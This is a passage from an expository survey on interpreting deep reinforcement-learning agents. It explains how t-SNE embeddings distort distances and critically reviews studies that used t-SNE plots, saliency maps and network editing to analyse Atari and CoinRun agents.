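$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

This is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, weighting centred on state $i$. Close neighbours get a high probability and distant states get almost none. The width $\sigma_i$ decides what counts as close, and the user sets it indirectly by choosing a *perplexity*,

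$$\text{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

Perplexity is roughly the effective number of neighbours. A state with 30 equally likely neighbours has a perplexity of exactly 30. For each state, the program searches for the Gaussian width that produces the chosen perplexity, so states in crowded regions get narrow Gaussians and isolated states get wide ones. It then combines the probabilities from both directions into a single number for each pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of states.

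Every state also needs a position $y_i$ on the plane. The algorithm computes a second set of probabilities from these positions, using a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

This curve, a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, has heavy tails: it falls off much more slowly with distance than a Gaussian does. The points start in a tiny random cloud, and the program moves them step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

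$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

When $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$, the two points are too far apart for their similarity, and the next step pulls them together. When $p_{ij}$ is smaller, the step pushes them apart.

Drawing similar states far apart increases $C$ much more than drawing dissimilar states close together. A pair of similar states with $p = 0.01$, drawn far apart so that $q = 0.0001$, adds 0.046 to $C$. With the values swapped, so that dissimilar states are drawn close together, the pair's own term is about −0.0005. This second error is penalised only indirectly, because all the $q_{ij}$ add up to 1 and a higher $q$ for this pair leaves less for the others. The algorithm therefore prioritises keeping near neighbours together.

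Researchers colour the points after t-SNE has positioned them, so colour has no effect on the positions. They usually colour each point by the agent's estimate of the state's value, which for a DQN is the highest Q-value. Zahavy and colleagues use red for high values and blue for low ones.

Smooth patches of colour on such a plot look like a discovery about the agent, but they follow partly from the arithmetic. A standard DQN computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of the same 512 activations, plus a constant. If $h$ and $h'$ are the activations for two states and $w_a$ holds the weights for action $a$, then

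$$|Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)| \le \lVert w_a \rVert \, \lVert h - h' \rVert.$$

States with nearly identical activations must have nearly identical Q-values. This is true even of an agent that plays badly or has random weights.

### Why gaps and cluster sizes mislead

A plane doesn't have enough room to preserve all the distances in the data. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a plane only three can. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this lack of room the crowding problem. If near neighbours keep their true distances, the space around them is too small for all the points at a moderate distance. The heavy-tailed curve solves this by letting moderate distances stretch.

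The stretching can be large. Suppose a state has one neighbour at distance 1 and another at distance 3, and that its Gaussian has a width of $\sigma = 1$. The two weights are $e^{-1/2}$ and $e^{-9/2}$, a ratio of $e^4$, or 54.6 to 1. If the near neighbour stays at distance 1 on the plot, its weight there is $1/(1+1^2) = 0.5$. The far neighbour, at plot distance $d$, must have a weight 54.6 times smaller:

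$$\frac{1}{1+d^2} = \frac{0.5}{54.6}, \qquad d = \sqrt{108.2} \approx 10.4.$$

A neighbour that was three times as far away now appears more than ten times as far away. The table gives the results for other distances and for a Gaussian twice as wide.

| True distance | Matching distance on the plot, $\sigma = 1$ | Matching distance on the plot, $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
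| 3 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 60.1 | 3.5 |

In a real plot, thousands of pairs affect the layout at once, so points rarely settle at exactly these positions. But the table shows why a gap between two clusters can't be read as a distance. The same true distance of 4 could appear as 60 or as 3.5, depending on a width that varies from point to point and isn't shown in the plot. When two points are more than a few widths apart, their target probability is practically zero, and the exact size of the gap hardly affects $C$.

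Perplexity controls these widths. If the only neighbours are at distances 1 and 3, the narrow Gaussian has a perplexity of 1.09 and the wide one has a perplexity of 1.79. Raising the perplexity from the first value to the second, a change of less than one neighbour, shrinks the farther neighbour's plotted distance from 10.4 to 2.1.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on artificial data whose true layout they knew. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size in the plot. They also tested three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity setting of 50 gave a good impression of the layout, but at lower settings the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good impression of the layout.

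A t-SNE plot of 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions showed distinct clumps at a perplexity of 2. Anyone who adjusts the settings until clusters appear can therefore find them in data that has none.

Plots of agents usually have a perplexity near the common default of 30. According to the *Parameter guide* for openTSNE, a widely available implementation, this setting preserves distances to about 30 nearest neighbours and gives almost no weight to the rest. Thirty neighbours are almost a third of a data set of 100 points, but only one in 4,000 of 120,000 game states. Many of a state's 30 neighbours are probably the frames just before or after it, since consecutive frames differ very little. Some of the strings and islands on a plot may therefore show only that games change gradually.

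The random starting positions also affect the result, because $C$ has many local minima and different runs can end in different ones. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of the result varied little from run to run. Wattenberg and colleagues found that the amount of variation depended on the data and the settings. Five runs on points that traced a knot gave essentially the same picture at a perplexity of 50, but at a perplexity of 2, three of the five broke the loop in different places.

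t-SNE preserves local neighbourhoods much better than the overall layout. Van der Maaten and Hinton tested how well it preserves neighbourhoods on images of handwritten digits, by guessing each digit from its nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.75% with the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% with only the two plot coordinates, computed with a version of t-SNE for large data sets. A viewer can therefore have some confidence that points in a tight group had similar activations, but can infer much less from the distance between two groups.

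### What researchers have read from the plots

Zahavy and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to learn an agent's strategy from t-SNE plots. They built an interactive tool in which clicking on a point shows the game frame and a saliency map beside it. They also wrote programs to extract hand-made features from each game, such as the ball's position in Breakout or the oxygen level in Seaquest, and coloured the points by these features. They report that this revealed patterns they could not have seen otherwise.

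In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks, Zahavy and colleagues found a group of clusters in which the agent carves a tunnel through the left side of the wall. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed there until it finished the tunnel. It then moved to other clusters, most of which differ in whether the ball is above or below the bricks. The researchers interpret the tunnel clusters as an *option*, a self-contained piece of behaviour with its own start and end.

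One small cluster came from a bug in the game emulator that sometimes lets the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. The network represented these moments separately and gave them the same high values as moments with a completed tunnel. It had evidently learned something about what happens next in such frames, because the pixels show an unfinished tunnel.

The Seaquest plots helped explain why the agent scored only about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts. In the game, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers, and must surface for oxygen. The clusters separated states by oxygen level and by whether the agent had picked up a diver, but having a diver did not raise the agent's value estimate. The agent never collected more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six, and it never explored the bottom of the screen. Zahavy and colleagues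 concluded that it shoots as many enemies as it can and has not learned what divers are for.

In their version of Pacman, the clusters followed the number of dots left in the maze. The agent collected the four bonus dots in a regular order, starting at the bottom left and then moving to the top right. A histogram of collection times confirmed that it took each one at a very specific time. States with a valuable bonus box on the screen had unusually low values. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to reward clipping, which limits every reward during training to between −1 and 1, so a box worth 100 points counts no more than an ordinary dot.

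The plots also pointed to a possible flaw in the training set-up. At the start of a game there are no earlier frames to stack, so the DQN receives blank ones. These opening states appeared in isolated spots on the plots and had wrong value estimates. Zahavy and colleagues suggest repeating the first frame instead of using blanks.

It is hard to say how much of this depended on t-SNE. A list of the submarine's positions would also show that it never dives to the bottom, and the histogram of bonus dots can be made without t-SNE. Zahavy and colleagues deliberately looked for the opening states to check how well the training set-up handled them. The emulator bug is better evidence for the method, because it formed its own cluster even though no hand-made feature was designed to detect it. The researchers still had to look at the frames and know the game to interpret that cluster.

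A plot can also separate states that a person would group together. Sun, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning low-dimensional state embeddings and metastable clusters from time series data*, recorded 47,936 states from a DQN playing Demon Attack, a shooting game. They compared a t-SNE plot of the raw activations with a plot made after an extra step, which moves two states closer together if similar events tend to follow them. Formally, the step estimates the distance

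$$\text{dist}(x,y) = \left( \int \big(p(z|x) - p(z|y)\big)^2 \, dz \right)^{1/2},$$

where $p(z|x)$ is the probability density of the next state $z$ after state $x$.

The second plot had clearer clusters. For example, the extra step brought together two frames that looked different and whose activations were far apart. In both frames, the laser was about to destroy a demon and the cannon was moving left. Sun and colleagues give only three such pairs, which they chose themselves, but these are enough to show that a large distance between activations doesn't always mean a different situation in the game.

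### From clusters to a simpler model of the agent

Reading clusters by eye is slow and subjective, and some of the sharpest criticism of it came from the same group. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) call the manual method tedious and say it needs "an experienced eye". They add that no quantitative evidence supported the earlier claim to have observed skills.

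Their alternative is an automatic summary called a semi-aggregated Markov decision process, or SAMDP. It describes each state by its two t-SNE coordinates and its estimated value, and a clustering program sorts the states into 15 to 25 groups. The program also takes into account the states near each one in time, so that a single odd frame doesn't start a new group. They treat each move from one group to another as a skill, and use the recorded games to measure how often the agent makes the move, how long it takes and how much reward it brings. The resulting diagram has about 20 boxes and a few arrows instead of 120,000 points.

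Baram and colleagues compared their chosen model with 10,000 models built from random groups, and none of the random models scored better on any of the criteria. But this is a weak comparison, because the criteria favor groups that the agent stays in for a long time, and random groups split up consecutive frames. Almost any sensible grouping would beat them.

They also tested whether the model could predict poor play. They estimated the moves between groups separately for the agent's best and worst games, then followed 60 new games. The program stopped a game when it began to look more like the worst ones. They call this the eject button, because in practice a human would take over at that point.

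| Game | Average score, all games | Average score, games not stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

The averages rose because the program removed games that were going badly, not because the agent played better or a human took over. To identify those games, the program must have had some information from the groups about how a game would turn out, at least in Breakout and Seaquest. The Pacman difference is small enough to be chance with 60 games.

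Baram and colleagues infer from results like these that a DQN learns an internal model of its game without being trained to. The eject button supports the more modest conclusion that a summary of the network's activity helps predict the score. The summary also inherits t-SNE's distortions, because the program groups states partly by their distances on the plot. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that the skills they identify depend on how the states are grouped, and that the model shows little about what the agent does within a skill.

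### Comparing several agents

A plot of hidden activity works for only one network. Two agents trained separately on the same game may use their neurons in completely different ways, so the 200th number in one agent's list of activations has no connection to the 200th in the other's. Plotting both agents' activations together with t-SNE could separate the agents even if they played identically.

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by plotting the game's memory instead. The Atari console has only 1,024 bits of working memory, which hold the full state of the game and mean the same thing whichever agent is playing. The Model Zoo is a public collection of agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 games, and its software can show many agents on one plot.

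In Seaquest, A2C and ES agents occupied much the same region of the plot, while Ape-X agents occupied a different one. Such and colleagues checked this in two other ways. Videos showed A2C and ES settling into the same poor strategy, and an image classifier trained to tell the algorithms apart from single frames often confused the two. With this support, the plot is good evidence about where the agents go in the game. It contains no information about how their networks represent what they see, because the networks were not used to make it.

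### Who can read them

Zahavy and colleagues could interpret their plots because they knew how the network worked, knew the games well and had written the programs that extracted the features. Greydanus and colleagues, who present their own saliency method, describe t-SNE clusters as uninformative to people without a background in machine learning, because a reader first has to understand what an embedding is. This is plausible, but they cite no evidence for it and did not test it, as their experiment with non-experts was about saliency maps.

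The claims in favour of the plots have no better support from experiments. Zahavy, Baram, Sun, Such and their colleagues all interpreted the plots themselves and did not measure what anyone else learned from them. Wattenberg and colleagues showed which misreadings are possible but did not measure how often people make them.

Evaluations of larger visual tools come closer to a test with users. *DRLViz* (2019) presents an interactive display for examining the decisions and memory of an agent that navigates a 3D world based on the game Doom. Three experienced researchers from two laboratories watched a ten-minute demonstration, used the tool for 35 minutes while thinking aloud, and answered open-ended questions. One of them had built the agent.

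Such a session can show whether experts find a tool usable and what ideas they get from it, but not that they understood the agent better, because all three used the tool and nobody scored their conclusions against a right answer. Three experts are also too few to rule out serious problems. If one expert in five misread the display, a group of three would contain no misreadings about half the time. *DRLViz* presents its results only as hints for hypotheses to test by other means.

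DQNViz is a similar tool for DQN agents. Saldanha et al. (2019), presenting their own tool in *ReLVis*, describe DQNViz as specialised to a single environment with a small set of discrete actions. Their criticism concerns what DQNViz can display, not how well people read it.

A controlled experiment on t-SNE plots would need a comparison group that sees the frames without the plot. In an interactive tool, people click on points to see frames, and they may learn mostly from the frames. One group should use the plot, and another should see the same frames in a list sorted by time or score. Both groups could then predict the agent's behaviour in situations they had not seen. Including both novices and machine-learning researchers would test Greydanus and colleagues' claim directly.

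### One point among thousands

Even a reader who knows all the distortions would learn little from a t-SNE plot about why the agent made a particular move. In the Seaquest-like case described earlier, a small change to the frame swapped Q-values of 15.04 and 15.00, and the agent switched to the other action. The two states would have the same colour on a plot because the highest Q-value is 15.04 in both. Their activations might also be almost identical. Colouring the points by action would show that the actions differed, but not why.

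Zahavy and colleagues point out that a few pixels in Seaquest show whether the submarine is carrying a diver, which determines whether surfacing refills the oxygen or costs a life. t-SNE compresses the whole network's response to a frame into two coordinates, neither of which has a meaning of its own. Nobody can tell from a point's position which part of the frame was responsible for it.

A t-SNE plot can still supply context that a saliency map lacks. If a frame lies on the route that usually ends in the refuelling cluster, a viewer has reason to think that the submarine is rising to get oxygen and will continue to the surface. This explains the move as part of a longer sequence, which is often what people want to know. But the explanation is based on following many games through the cluster, and it applies to every frame there, including the few in which the agent does something else.

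The plot is least useful for questions about what the agent would have done in a different situation. Standard t-SNE positions only the states it was run on and has no formula for adding a new one. Zahavy and colleagues got around this by assigning each new state to the nearest group in their simplified model. To find out whether Ms. Pacman would still turn left with the ghost removed, a researcher has to edit the frame and run the network again, as perturbation methods do. The new Q-values then show which action the agent would choose, so the plot isn't needed.

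## What researchers have concluded from saliency maps of their own agents

Researchers mostly use saliency maps of agents informally. They train an agent, record it playing, lay the maps over the video and describe the strategy they think it is using. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour.

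Researchers who interpret saliency maps of their own agents are doing expert case analysis, which can reveal things nobody had thought to measure. But the person interpreting the maps usually also chose the frames, knows the game well and trained the agent. It therefore helps to separate what a map showed from what the researchers inferred, and to check whether other evidence confirmed the inference.

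### Four readings of Atari agents

Greydanus and colleagues trained their actor-critic agents for 40 million frames each. They made videos of the blur maps for the three strongest agents, covering three episodes of 2,000 frames, and noted whatever stood out.

Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. From ordinary video, they thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They changed their minds after seeing the saliency maps, where little was bright except the agent's own paddle as the ball approached, and the brightness centred on the ball after the shot. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves, which worked because the ball and the opponent were fully predictable, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent.

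The first map showed that blurring the ball in the current frame hardly changed the network's output. The agent could still have been using the ball's position, because the blur didn't affect its memory of earlier frames. A memorised routine and a good running estimate of the ball's path could produce the same map. To tell them apart, researchers would have to nudge the ball in mid-flight or change the opponent, and Greydanus and colleagues report neither test. The second map can't distinguish them either, since by the researchers' own account neither paddle can affect the outcome at that point.

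Video of the agent playing Space Invaders didn't show whether it was spraying shots at dense groups of aliens or aiming at individual ones. The actor's saliency map highlighted one alien, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien later, when the agent fired and a reward was close. Greydanus and colleagues read this as a sophisticated aiming strategy. They could have checked by counting how often the highlighted alien was the next to be hit, but they give only one example. In it, the critic's map also highlighted an alien that the agent had just destroyed, so a highlighted alien isn't always a target.

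The Breakout agent tunnels through the wall of bricks, so Greydanus and colleagues expected possible tunnel locations to be bright in the saliency maps from early in the game. Instead, the critic's map went from fairly inactive to bright at the far left of the wall within 20 frames, and it stayed bright there for another 70. They describe this as a "tunneling mode" that the agent takes a single frame to enter or leave. But the critic doesn't choose the actions. Its map shows a sudden change in what the predicted reward depended on, which could happen simply because a breakthrough was getting close.

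The tunnel clusters on Zahavy and colleagues' t-SNE plots make it more plausible that the agent has a distinct tunnelling phase, but they don't show that the highlighted bricks caused its moves. Atrey and colleagues later ran experiments to test whether they did.

Greydanus and colleagues also used saliency maps to debug agents that played Ms. Pacman badly. For several partly trained agents, the maps highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts or Ms. Pacman. Eating dots changes how a corridor looks, so the researchers suggested that the agents used the corridors to track their position. They also inferred that the agents failed to avoid ghosts because the agents weren't tracking them. This led the researchers to check the rewards, where they noticed that being caught by a ghost scored zero instead of incurring a penalty.

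This reading led to the most solid discovery of the four, because anyone can check the reward without trusting the map. The explanation based on it is less certain, because an agent that loses a life also loses the dots it would have eaten with that life, so it has some reason to avoid ghosts even without a penalty. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that this signal was too sparse for their agent to learn from. They could have tested this by adding a penalty, retraining the agent and checking whether the ghosts became bright on the map, but they don't report doing so.

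The researchers diagnosed two other weak agents the same way. In Frostbite, the map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen rather than the platform the agent had to jump to next. In Enduro, it highlighted distant mountains rather than the car ahead. Both diagnoses assume the researchers know what a good player's map would look like. There is better evidence that the method can find a strong dependence when one exists, because it picked out artificial hints the researchers had planted in other agents' frames.

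### Memorised policies and programming errors

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that gradient maps can show when an agent scores well by memorising a routine. They got their best results from guided backpropagation, which works like an ordinary gradient map but discards negative values on the way back through the network.

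Rosynski and colleagues' main example is a Seaquest agent whose submarine stayed at one depth and shot at whatever came from the left or right. The advantage map showed strong gradients around a fish at that depth and hardly any around fish elsewhere. They concluded that the agent had memorised its behaviour, and predicted that it could hardly react if fish began to swim diagonally across the screen.

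They report no test with diagonal fish. Anyone watching the game can see that the submarine stays at one depth. The map adds that distant fish barely affected the output in the frame they examined, which could also be true of a flexible agent that responds to the nearest threat first. The prediction is plausible, but the map alone is weak evidence for it.

The maps were more clearly useful for finding mistakes in code. A network with separate value and advantage branches scored over 3,000 points, about as well as a similar network, so nothing seemed wrong. But the map showed strong, chaotic gradients in the value branch, which Rosynski and colleagues traced to two errors in the code: a wrongly connected layer and a fault in how the branches were merged.

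For single decisions, they found no visible relationship between the features that Grad-CAM highlighted and the action the agent chose. Grad-CAM is a gradient method that can make a separate map for each action, and they had expected it to emphasise the fish that the agent was fleeing or hunting. An agent can also recognise something without having learned how to respond to it. The value map of the Seaquest agent highlighted the oxygen bar as the oxygen ran out, but the agent had never learned to surface.

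In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) tested a similar suspicion. They trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving right. Blur maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard, which change as the agent progresses but don't show the obstacles ahead. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the target training reward of 5,000.

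Song and colleagues then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. This is good evidence that the scoreboard was a harmful shortcut, but both experiments used newly trained agents, so they don't measure how much the agent in the original map relied on the scoreboard.

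### Editing the network to check a reading

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues tested their interpretation of a network on that same network. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, where it had to dodge enemies and stationary buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end. Their maps attribute the critic's estimate to activity in a hidden layer instead of to pixels. In that layer they found features that seemed to detect objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

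The agent failed about one level in 200. Hilton and colleagues stepped through a few of these failures and could usually explain them. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent detected it too late to avoid it. They also found moments when the network seemed to detect something that wasn't there. The critic's estimated chance of success once rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved shape in the background resembled a coin.

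These were hand-picked cases, so they devised a stricter test. If a feature really detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent hit more buzzsaws without affecting much else. Each feature corresponds to a direction $v$ in the layer's activity. They multiplied the weights of the next layer by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^T}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

which removes the part of the activity that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure.

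| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and left other kinds of failure almost unchanged. The second edit was less precise. Failures from enemies moving right also rose, from 12 levels to 97, possibly because enemies can change direction. Still, the predictions were specific and mostly correct, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of a few frames.

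When the buzzsaws were invisible (last row), the agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them. Removing the feature had only about 40% of that effect. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws that their interface did not identify.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version of CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then placed it elsewhere. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The network that Hilton and colleagues had interpreted does the same, although their maps showed coins raising the critic's estimate, which might suggest that the agent was trying to reach the coin.

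In the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, the critic didn't seem to value the coin either. Across 950 images, its estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference. Gradient maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, the researchers made it permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. A map of the critic would therefore have suggested the wrong goal for the actor.

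### Measuring attention throughout training

Beylier and colleagues criticise the usual practice of interpreting a few frames from a trained agent, which they say is prone to "post-hoc storytelling and confirmation bias". They instead track each object's average share of the saliency throughout training. They call this share "attention", but it measures only the object's influence on the network. They also compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat key results with other saliency methods and test the agents' behaviour separately.

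Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. The algorithms included A2C and PPO, which are actor-critic methods, and QR-DQN, a DQN variant that predicts a range of possible returns. In Breakout, all four kinds of agent first shifted attention from the bricks and score display to the ball and paddle, before their scores noticeably improved. Their attention profiles then diverged. The researchers also changed the colour of the bricks and measured the change in reward as a fraction of the original reward.

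| Algorithm | Final Breakout score | Attention to bricks | Change in reward with recoloured bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C and PPO | about 400 | about 20% | about 0 |
| QR-DQN | about 400 | about 60% | approaching −1 |
| DQN | about 200 | about 60% | approaching −1 |

QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO, so the scores were no warning that it would fail almost completely when the bricks changed colour. As a control, Beylier and colleagues recoloured a similar number of pixels in the score display and wall, which had no measurable effect on any algorithm. The profiles also differed between algorithms in the other three games, but they tested recolouring only in Breakout.

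They traced part of the difference to the replay buffer, the store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN learn from. With a larger buffer, attention to the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents became less robust to the colour change. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. They trained only three agents for each buffer size.

In a custom version of Pong, researchers added a second ball that earned no reward. The agents still gave it some attention and sometimes played it when they could reach only one of the two. This finding is useful because a score doesn't show that an agent is wasting effort on something irrelevant. In 100 controlled trials per agent, the agents most often chose the ball they had given more attention.

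Their results for a simulated human arm are less convincing. The arm had to press one of four buttons, and the agents relied more on signals about its position and movement than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained others with buttons that shifted by 10 cm. These agents gave the buttons more attention (p = 0.009), but they also performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4, so the difference in attention could partly reflect how well each group had learned the task. A statistical test of the same comparison with gradient maps was inconclusive.

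The exact percentages also need caution because the share given to each object varied between saliency methods, although all four methods showed DQN and QR-DQN's preference for bricks. Researchers also have to decide in advance which objects to label, and labels such as "ball" and "paddle" can't capture relationships such as the distance between the two.

### Comparing agents with human gaze

Beylier and colleagues found only two earlier studies that had systematically analysed agents' saliency maps. They say one of them showed that agents' attention gradually became more like human gaze as performance improved. In that study, *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made blur maps of PPO agents on six Atari games. They compared the maps with predictions of where a person would look in a given frame, which came from a model trained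 on eye-tracking data from expert players.

The average correlation between the two kinds of map rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. Most of the difference remained, so "converged" is generous. The correlation before training means that even an untrained network responds to some of the things people look at. Rosynski and colleagues had proposed using maps as an early sign of learning, after one method highlighted game objects at 325 training episodes, long before the score improved. Without a comparison with an untrained network, it is hard to know how much of that highlighting was due to learning.

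During training, the similarity between the agents' saliency maps and human gaze correlated with game score, at 0.813 on average. Guo and colleagues call this similarity a reliable predictor of changes in performance. But both quantities tend to rise during training, so the correlation doesn't show that attending to the same things as people makes an agent play better.

Guo and colleagues also used human gaze to diagnose agents' mistakes. For each game, they collected 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life. They blamed poor perception if the agent's maps were less like human gaze than usual, and a poor choice of action if the maps were more like it. By this rule, the agents had a perception problem in Montezuma's Revenge and a decision problem in Seaquest and Ms. Pacman. In their Ms. Pacman example, the agent ran into a ghost that both its own map and the human map had highlighted.

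Greydanus and colleagues had used the same blur method on Ms. Pacman and reached the opposite conclusion. Both teams may be right about their own agents, which were trained with different algorithms. But neither team tested its conclusion by changing the ghosts and watching what the agent did.

Human gaze is also an imperfect standard, because people can remember an object or notice it without looking straight at it. For example, they rarely look at the number of lives left, although it matters in the long run. An agent whose map highlights the lives counter hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Guo and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then changing the game to test them.

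### Whether another expert would agree

These studies rarely checked whether other specialists would interpret the same pictures the same way. Hilton and colleagues came closest. They trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 CoinRun levels, and two researchers independently judged how many of the features in each network were interpretable. Neither was told how many levels a network had been trained on, though they could sometimes guess.

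For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%. For one trained on 10,000 levels, the figures were 90% and 56.25%. Both generally found more interpretable features in networks trained on many levels. They agreed much more about this trend than about individual networks. Hilton and colleagues call the process of judging features "subjective and noisy".

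Saliency maps have given specialists useful ideas about where to look for faults. Researchers confirmed some of these ideas, but only by inspecting the code, changing the game or editing the network. Forming the ideas also took knowledge that most viewers lack, such as what the blur leaves unchanged or which branch of the network a map describes. An expert's success with a map is therefore little evidence that other people would learn the same thing from it.

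## Whether saliency maps show what drives the agent

A person can reach a correct view of the agent from an unfaithful map only by luck or by already knowing the game. If a map of Ms. Pacman at the junction highlights a ghost that the network ignores, a careful viewer will wrongly expect the agent to move differently once the ghost is gone. Studying the map for longer wouldn't correct this mistake, and a sharper map would only make the viewer more confident in it.

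Researchers therefore have to check a map against the network, but nobody has a correct map to compare it with. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, call this a lack of ground truth. Explaining a system simple enough for people to understand already doesn't test the explanation method, and if a system is complex enough to need an explanation, nobody independently knows the right one.

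### Human opinion as a substitute

One way around the problem is to check whether a map highlights what people consider important. Ji, Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Explain* (2025), asked 30 people which objects matter most in three Atari games and which objects each kind of map seemed to highlight. For each question, they listed the objects that more than half of the participants chose. They then measured the overlap by dividing the number of objects on both lists by the number on at least one.

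In Pong, most participants chose the two paddles and the ball as important. Most also thought the blur map highlighted these three objects, but 68% thought it highlighted the score display, which only 11% considered important. The blur map gets 3/4 by this formula. If the agent does respond to the score display, the formula penalizes the map for correctly highlighting it.

Ji and colleagues' agent scored 1, 1 and 0.67 on the three games after they trained it to attend to objects that people had marked. This training may change what the network uses, so its maps could show what drives the agent as well as match what people marked. Ji and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument about their network's design, but they did not test whether removing an object changed the agent's choice.

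Research on image classifiers suggests caution. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines several ways of training a classifier so that its explanations look right, and finds that the explanations' agreement with people improved more reliably than their fidelity to the model. In one setting, most gradient maps moved away from a misleading patch and towards the object in the photograph, but fidelity scores rose for some methods and fell for others.

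### Turning a bright region into a testable claim

The best-known challenge to saliency maps of agents is *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, by Atrey, Clary and Jensen. Of the 46 claims they collected from 11 papers, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. The papers offered no such evidence for the 21 claims based on gradient maps or the 9 based on attention maps.

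These percentages depend heavily on two papers. In the full list of claims, 17 come from Yang and colleagues' *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018) and 8 from Greydanus and colleagues. But 18 of the other 21 claims were also untested.

In the three cases where researchers gathered further evidence, it supported the claim. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their visualisations that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside its usual route. The agent went past without eating it. Their Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left, which cleared the aliens' triangular formation. It kept doing so after they inverted the triangle, although the tactic no longer worked. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air. They watched more games and found that it died mainly from suffocation, not collisions.

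Atrey, Clary and Jensen also object that some claims can't be proved wrong. Their example is Zahavy and colleagues' remark that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. This claim may be easier to make testable than they suggest. A researcher could replace the diver with an enemy in the same place and check whether the Q-values stay the same. But the original claim doesn't include a prediction like this, so someone would first have to work out what "misunderstood" predicts.

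Atrey, Clary and Jensen propose a template to force the translation:

$$X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ resulting in } B.$$

Here $X$ is a set of things a person can name in the image, $R$ is what the network has supposedly learned to represent, and $B$ is behaviour over many frames. For the Breakout tunnel, $X$ is the bricks, $R$ is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and $B$ is moving the paddle to send the ball there.

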